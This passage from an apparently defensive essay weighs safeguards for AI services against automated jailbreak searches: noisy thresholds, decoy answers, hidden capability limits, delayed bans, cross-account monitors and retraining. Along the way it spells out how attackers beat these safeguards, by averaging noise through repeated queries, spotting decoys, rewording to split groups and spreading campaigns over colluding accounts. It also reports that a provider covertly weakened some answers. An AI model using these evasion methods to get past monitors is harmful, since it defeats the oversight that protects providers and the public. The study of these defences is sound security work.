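A provider could also add noise to the verdicts. The crudest way is to reverse a small share of them at random, but reversals in either direction cause problems. If the provider let through 5% of the requests it would otherwise block, an attacker would need 20 attempts on average to get the same request through unchanged. If the provider instead blocked 1% of harmless requests at random, it would block 20 times as much traffic as Anthropic's system does.

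A better design adds noise only near the boundary. For example, if the classifier's threshold is normally 0.5, the service could draw a threshold at random between 0.45 and 0.55 for each request. Clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests would get the same verdicts as before, but a request that scores 0.500 would be blocked half the time, and one that scores 0.505 would be blocked 55% of the time.

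To find out which of two wordings is better, the attacker has to send each many times and compare the block rates. A standard formula gives the number of queries per wording for 95% confidence and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

For block rates of 50% and 55%, this is 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 queries per wording.

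| Block rates to tell apart | Queries per wording |
|---|---|
| 50% and 75% | 55 |
| 50% and 60% | 380 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52.5% | 6,260 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

Noise increases the number of queries an attacker needs, but with enough queries the attacker can measure any difference, however small. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner similarly defeated randomised image defences by averaging over many random draws.

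A random threshold also lets an attacker estimate the score, which the provider meant to hide, by repeating each query enough times. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the service would block both the 0.500 wording and the 0.505 wording every time, so repetition could not distinguish them.

Those comparisons are cheap unless flags cost the attacker money. At the $0.0005 per query of UK AISI's search, 3,120 queries cost $1.56. But the service would block about 1,640 of them, and if it banned accounts after 20 flags and a new account cost $10, the comparison would use up 82 accounts and cost about $820. A practical search would cost less because it wouldn't need 95% confidence at every step. Noise is most useful when each flag costs money, because it multiplies the number of flags the attacker triggers.

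A provider can make the noise harder to average away by computing it from the request's text and a secret key. This is a proper key in Kerckhoffs's sense, since it is random and easy to replace. Because the same request always gets the same verdict, the attacker has to average over slightly different wordings, whose true scores also differ a little. That makes the measurements less precise but doesn't prevent them.

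### Decoy answers

Some defences give the attacker a false success instead of a failure. ProAct, built by Zhao and colleagues, starts when the model refuses a request. A second model receives a summary of the request and writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. A third model judges whether the reply would pass for harmful, and the second revises it until it does or the system reaches a limit. An automated attack that accepts the reply as a success stops searching.

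The team ran four automated attacks against six models on four sets of harmful requests. With ProAct, the success rate was below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, though in 18 of those it was already below 5% without ProAct. The largest drop was from 94% to 0%. ProAct was least effective against X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation and still succeeded 3% to 80% of the time. Adding ProAct to an output filter cut X-Teaming's success rate to 2% or less on every set of requests. The combination was much less effective against another attack, DAGR, which still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

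The set-up favoured the defence. By default, GPT-4.1-mini judged replies for both the attack programs and ProAct, so ProAct revised its decoys to satisfy the same model they had to fool. When GPT-5 was ProAct's judge, 89% of the decoys passed, but only after revisions guided by GPT-5's comments. A defender wouldn't have access to such comments from an attacker's private judge.

The attack programs also didn't know that decoys were possible. A program that expects them can keep searching after an apparent success and check the answers more carefully. Research on decoy servers, which companies set up to attract and study hackers, suggests that knowing about decoys makes a large difference. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one AI hacking agent correctly identified such servers in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% without the description. However, *A Gingerbread House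 for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which agents kept acting on traps they had reported recognising.

Two other designs use decoys to keep an attacker talking. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system in which one component wastes the attacker's time with ambiguous replies and another offers answers that seem useful but evade the question. In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025), a specially trained "bait model" adds a vague answer and a follow-up question, meant to get the user to reveal more about their intentions. The paper rates decoys on how attractive they are and on whether they contain dangerous information that someone could use directly. The follow-up question could also help honest users by giving them a chance to explain themselves.

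Publicizing decoys might even make them more effective against novices. Novices can't check technical instructions, so once they know some answers are fake, they can't trust any of them. Experts lose only some time because they can check the answers.

But a student or a journalist can't check either. ProAct responds to every safety refusal, including mistaken ones, so a security engineer whose harmless question the model wrongly refused would get meaningless text presented as an answer. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they measured it with IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions about things like format. Models have little reason to refuse IFEval's questions, so the result is weak evidence about people whose legitimate questions look dangerous.

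### Limits that users can't see

Anthropic briefly used a similar defence on real customers. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company released Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that weakened its answers to requests about building leading AI models. The model still replied, and users got no sign that its answers had been weakened. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it affected about 0.03% of traffic.

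Researchers objected to the invisible safeguards within hours, and Anthropic made them visible the next day. Its statement to developers, which frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, explains that it first hid them because visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, and that takes time. Invisible ones could be narrower, the company said, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to a weaker model and shows a notice.

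The argument for hiding the signal is partly right. If nobody can tell which requests trigger a safeguard, a rough one can last longer. Secrecy also let Anthropic block fewer requests, which is better for honest users, at least on average, than a broad visible filter.

The likely targets, however, were competing AI developers, who are better than almost anyone at measuring a model's answers and could test it on tasks whose solutions they already knew. Ordinary researchers would usually lack the time for such tests. Once they knew about the policy, they had reason to doubt far more than 0.03% of the answers they received. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category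 of restriction altogether.

### Late bans and ban waves

Online game companies have the longest experience with delayed punishment. Valve, which runs the Steam game store, has long waited before banning players caught by its anti-cheat system. Immediate bans would let cheat writers test each version and learn exactly what the system detects. In February 2023, Valve banned more than 40,000 accounts at once in its game Dota 2. An update had added data that normal play never reads, so any program that read it had to be a cheat. Activision has used decoys in Call of Duty, where suspected cheaters can see imaginary opponents that nobody else sees.

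Delaying bans still works when everyone knows about it, because the cheat's author can't tell which of many actions led to the ban. A trap like the one in Dota 2 works only until someone notices it, so Valve lost little by announcing it after the bans.

Delaying a ban hides less on an AI service, because the attacker has already seen the classifier block each request. The delay conceals only the rules for closing accounts, such as how many flags an account can get or how the provider links accounts. Closing linked accounts together protects these rules better than closing them one by one.

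Delaying bans also does more damage with jailbreak searches than with game cheats, because a search may finish within a week, while a cheat only spoils more matches. At ten queries a second, 660,000 queries take about 18 hours. A provider could delay bans for accounts that merely break minor rules and act immediately when the flags resemble an automated search, though this would reveal something about what it considers a search.

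Honest users suffer more from a delayed ban than from an immediate one, because they have to work out which conversation from the past several weeks caused it. Until they know, they can't easily write a useful appeal.

### Looking across queries

To detect an attacker's search directly, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that an image-classification service remember each account's past images and compare new ones with them. A decision-based attack sends thousands of nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. An attacker could respond by spreading the images over many accounts. Blacklight (2022) countered this by storing compact fingerprints of all users' queries and looking for near-duplicates across accounts.

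Feng and colleagues (2023) then showed that such defences were insecure. Their attacks first used the defence's rejections to learn how similar two images could be before it reacted, then kept later queries just far enough apart. This raised the success rate of existing attacks from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. A monitor that silently adds to an account's record reveals less to an attacker than one that rejects queries immediately, but it also lets the search continue for longer.

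UK AISI recommended batch-level monitoring after its attack on deployed classifiers, and experiments with language models have since tested the idea. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied attackers who split a hacking task into innocent-looking parts and send each from a different account. Their monitor works in steps:

1. An ordinary safety classifier gives each request a suspicion score.
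2. The monitor converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from all accounts.
3. When a group has accumulated enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one.

The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. The researchers mixed attacks with recorded conversations from harmless coding and web tasks and compared their monitor with one that judges each conversation alone.

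| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and the false alarms would be hard to tolerate. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, a provider with a million harmless conversations a day would refuse 14,700 of them. The monitor's advantage also shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real traffic probably contains far fewer than one harmful conversation in a hundred. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so a caught campaign may still have succeeded.

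Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and how it grouped their requests, which made this a much harder test for the monitor than a typical attack. They found that changing vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, and that ambiguous examples stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The team changed the design to reduce both problems. In the exercise, the monitor caught 82% of the sessions in which testers tried to manipulate the language model that reviews each group.

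The testers also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks it wasn't designed for, because people refining a jailbreak reused variants of it even after switching accounts. Each failed attempt gave the monitor more evidence against the next one. Brown and colleagues concede that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the parts, or who has a strong jailbreak, can get past the monitor.

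*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examined a harder problem, in which an attacker tries to copy a model by collecting its answers through many accounts and each query looks ordinary. Khilar, an independent researcher, hid 50 colluding accounts among the genuine ones in each week of real chat logs, then tested the finished detector on 17 later weeks that had not been used to design it. It caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. A version designed for colluders who mixed in natural-looking requests caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks. Monitors that examined one account at a time had caught essentially none during development.

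The colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, whereas 50 colluders on a service with 100,000 accounts would make up 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that worked reliably without frequent false alarms. In another test, a detector raised no false alarms in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 separate weeks, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 12%.

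Detection is difficult because honest users also act together. Students send the same homework problem, and companies run the same script from several accounts. One of Khilar's detectors flagged groups testing the model on mathematics questions in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real copying. He also proves a limit on any such test. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, the test can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. With π at 10% and α at 1%, the limit is one week in ten.

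Imitating honest users more closely usually delays detection but doesn't prevent it. In Khilar's model, detecting a persistent campaign takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where D measures how much its weekly traffic differs from normal traffic. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, this is about nine weeks, and halving D doubles it. Evading every detector also limited campaigns to at most 42% of the ability that a detectable campaign transferred to the copy.

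A jailbreak search should be easier to spot than this kind of copying, since its queries resemble one another and many draw flags. But attackers who know how the monitor works can weaken it. In one of Khilar's tests, choosing prompts to evade the detector cut the detector's success from 80% to 31%. Campaigns that started slowly were even harder to catch, because the detector learned to treat their traffic as normal. Khilar concludes that query monitoring is "a filter, not a wall", and works much better alongside payment and network data. Given 30% of the colluding accounts, a detector found nearly all the others, though this test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size.

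### Retraining on the attacks that get through

When an attack gets through, a provider can add it to its training data. *Rapid Response* (2024) tests ways to do this from very few examples. Its methods rely on what the paper calls jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates many variants of each observed attack. The provider can then fine-tune its input classifier on these variants or train a small classifier on their embeddings. A third method takes the five known attacks most similar to a new request and puts them in the prompt of the model that judges it. This doesn't require retraining the judging model, so a provider could probably have it working within hours.

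Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kinds, and more than 15-fold on a set that differed from the examples. The repair therefore generalises, but much less well to attacks unlike those the provider has seen. A 15-fold cut would reduce a success rate of 30% to 2%, and an attacker who tried 50 times would still expect one success.

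Attacks in general change slowly enough for retraining to help. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a classifier on one month of jailbreaks and tracked its confidence on later ones. Without retraining, the classifier would eventually become ineffective, but the change was fairly gradual. Finding new attacks to train on is laborious, however. To find 54 jailbreaks among their supposedly harmless prompts, the researchers had to read 1,200 that had produced toxic replies, or about 22 for each jailbreak.

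Although public jailbreaks change slowly, an attacker can still search for a weakness in a specific classifier. UK AISI warns that its method is a general algorithm, so a company can't stop it by patching one attack. After a patch, the attacker can run the search again for another few hundred dollars in queries, plus the cost of any banned accounts. Weekly retraining makes the attacker pay for the search repeatedly, which helps if the search is expensive but adds little if bans are lenient and accounts are cheap.

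Retraining doesn't depend on secrecy, so attackers gain little from knowing that it happens, except that they learn that using a jailbreak exposes it to the provider. A jailbreak sold to many customers will probably stop working quickly, but someone who needs only ten answers may get them in a single afternoon, before the provider has any examples to retrain on.
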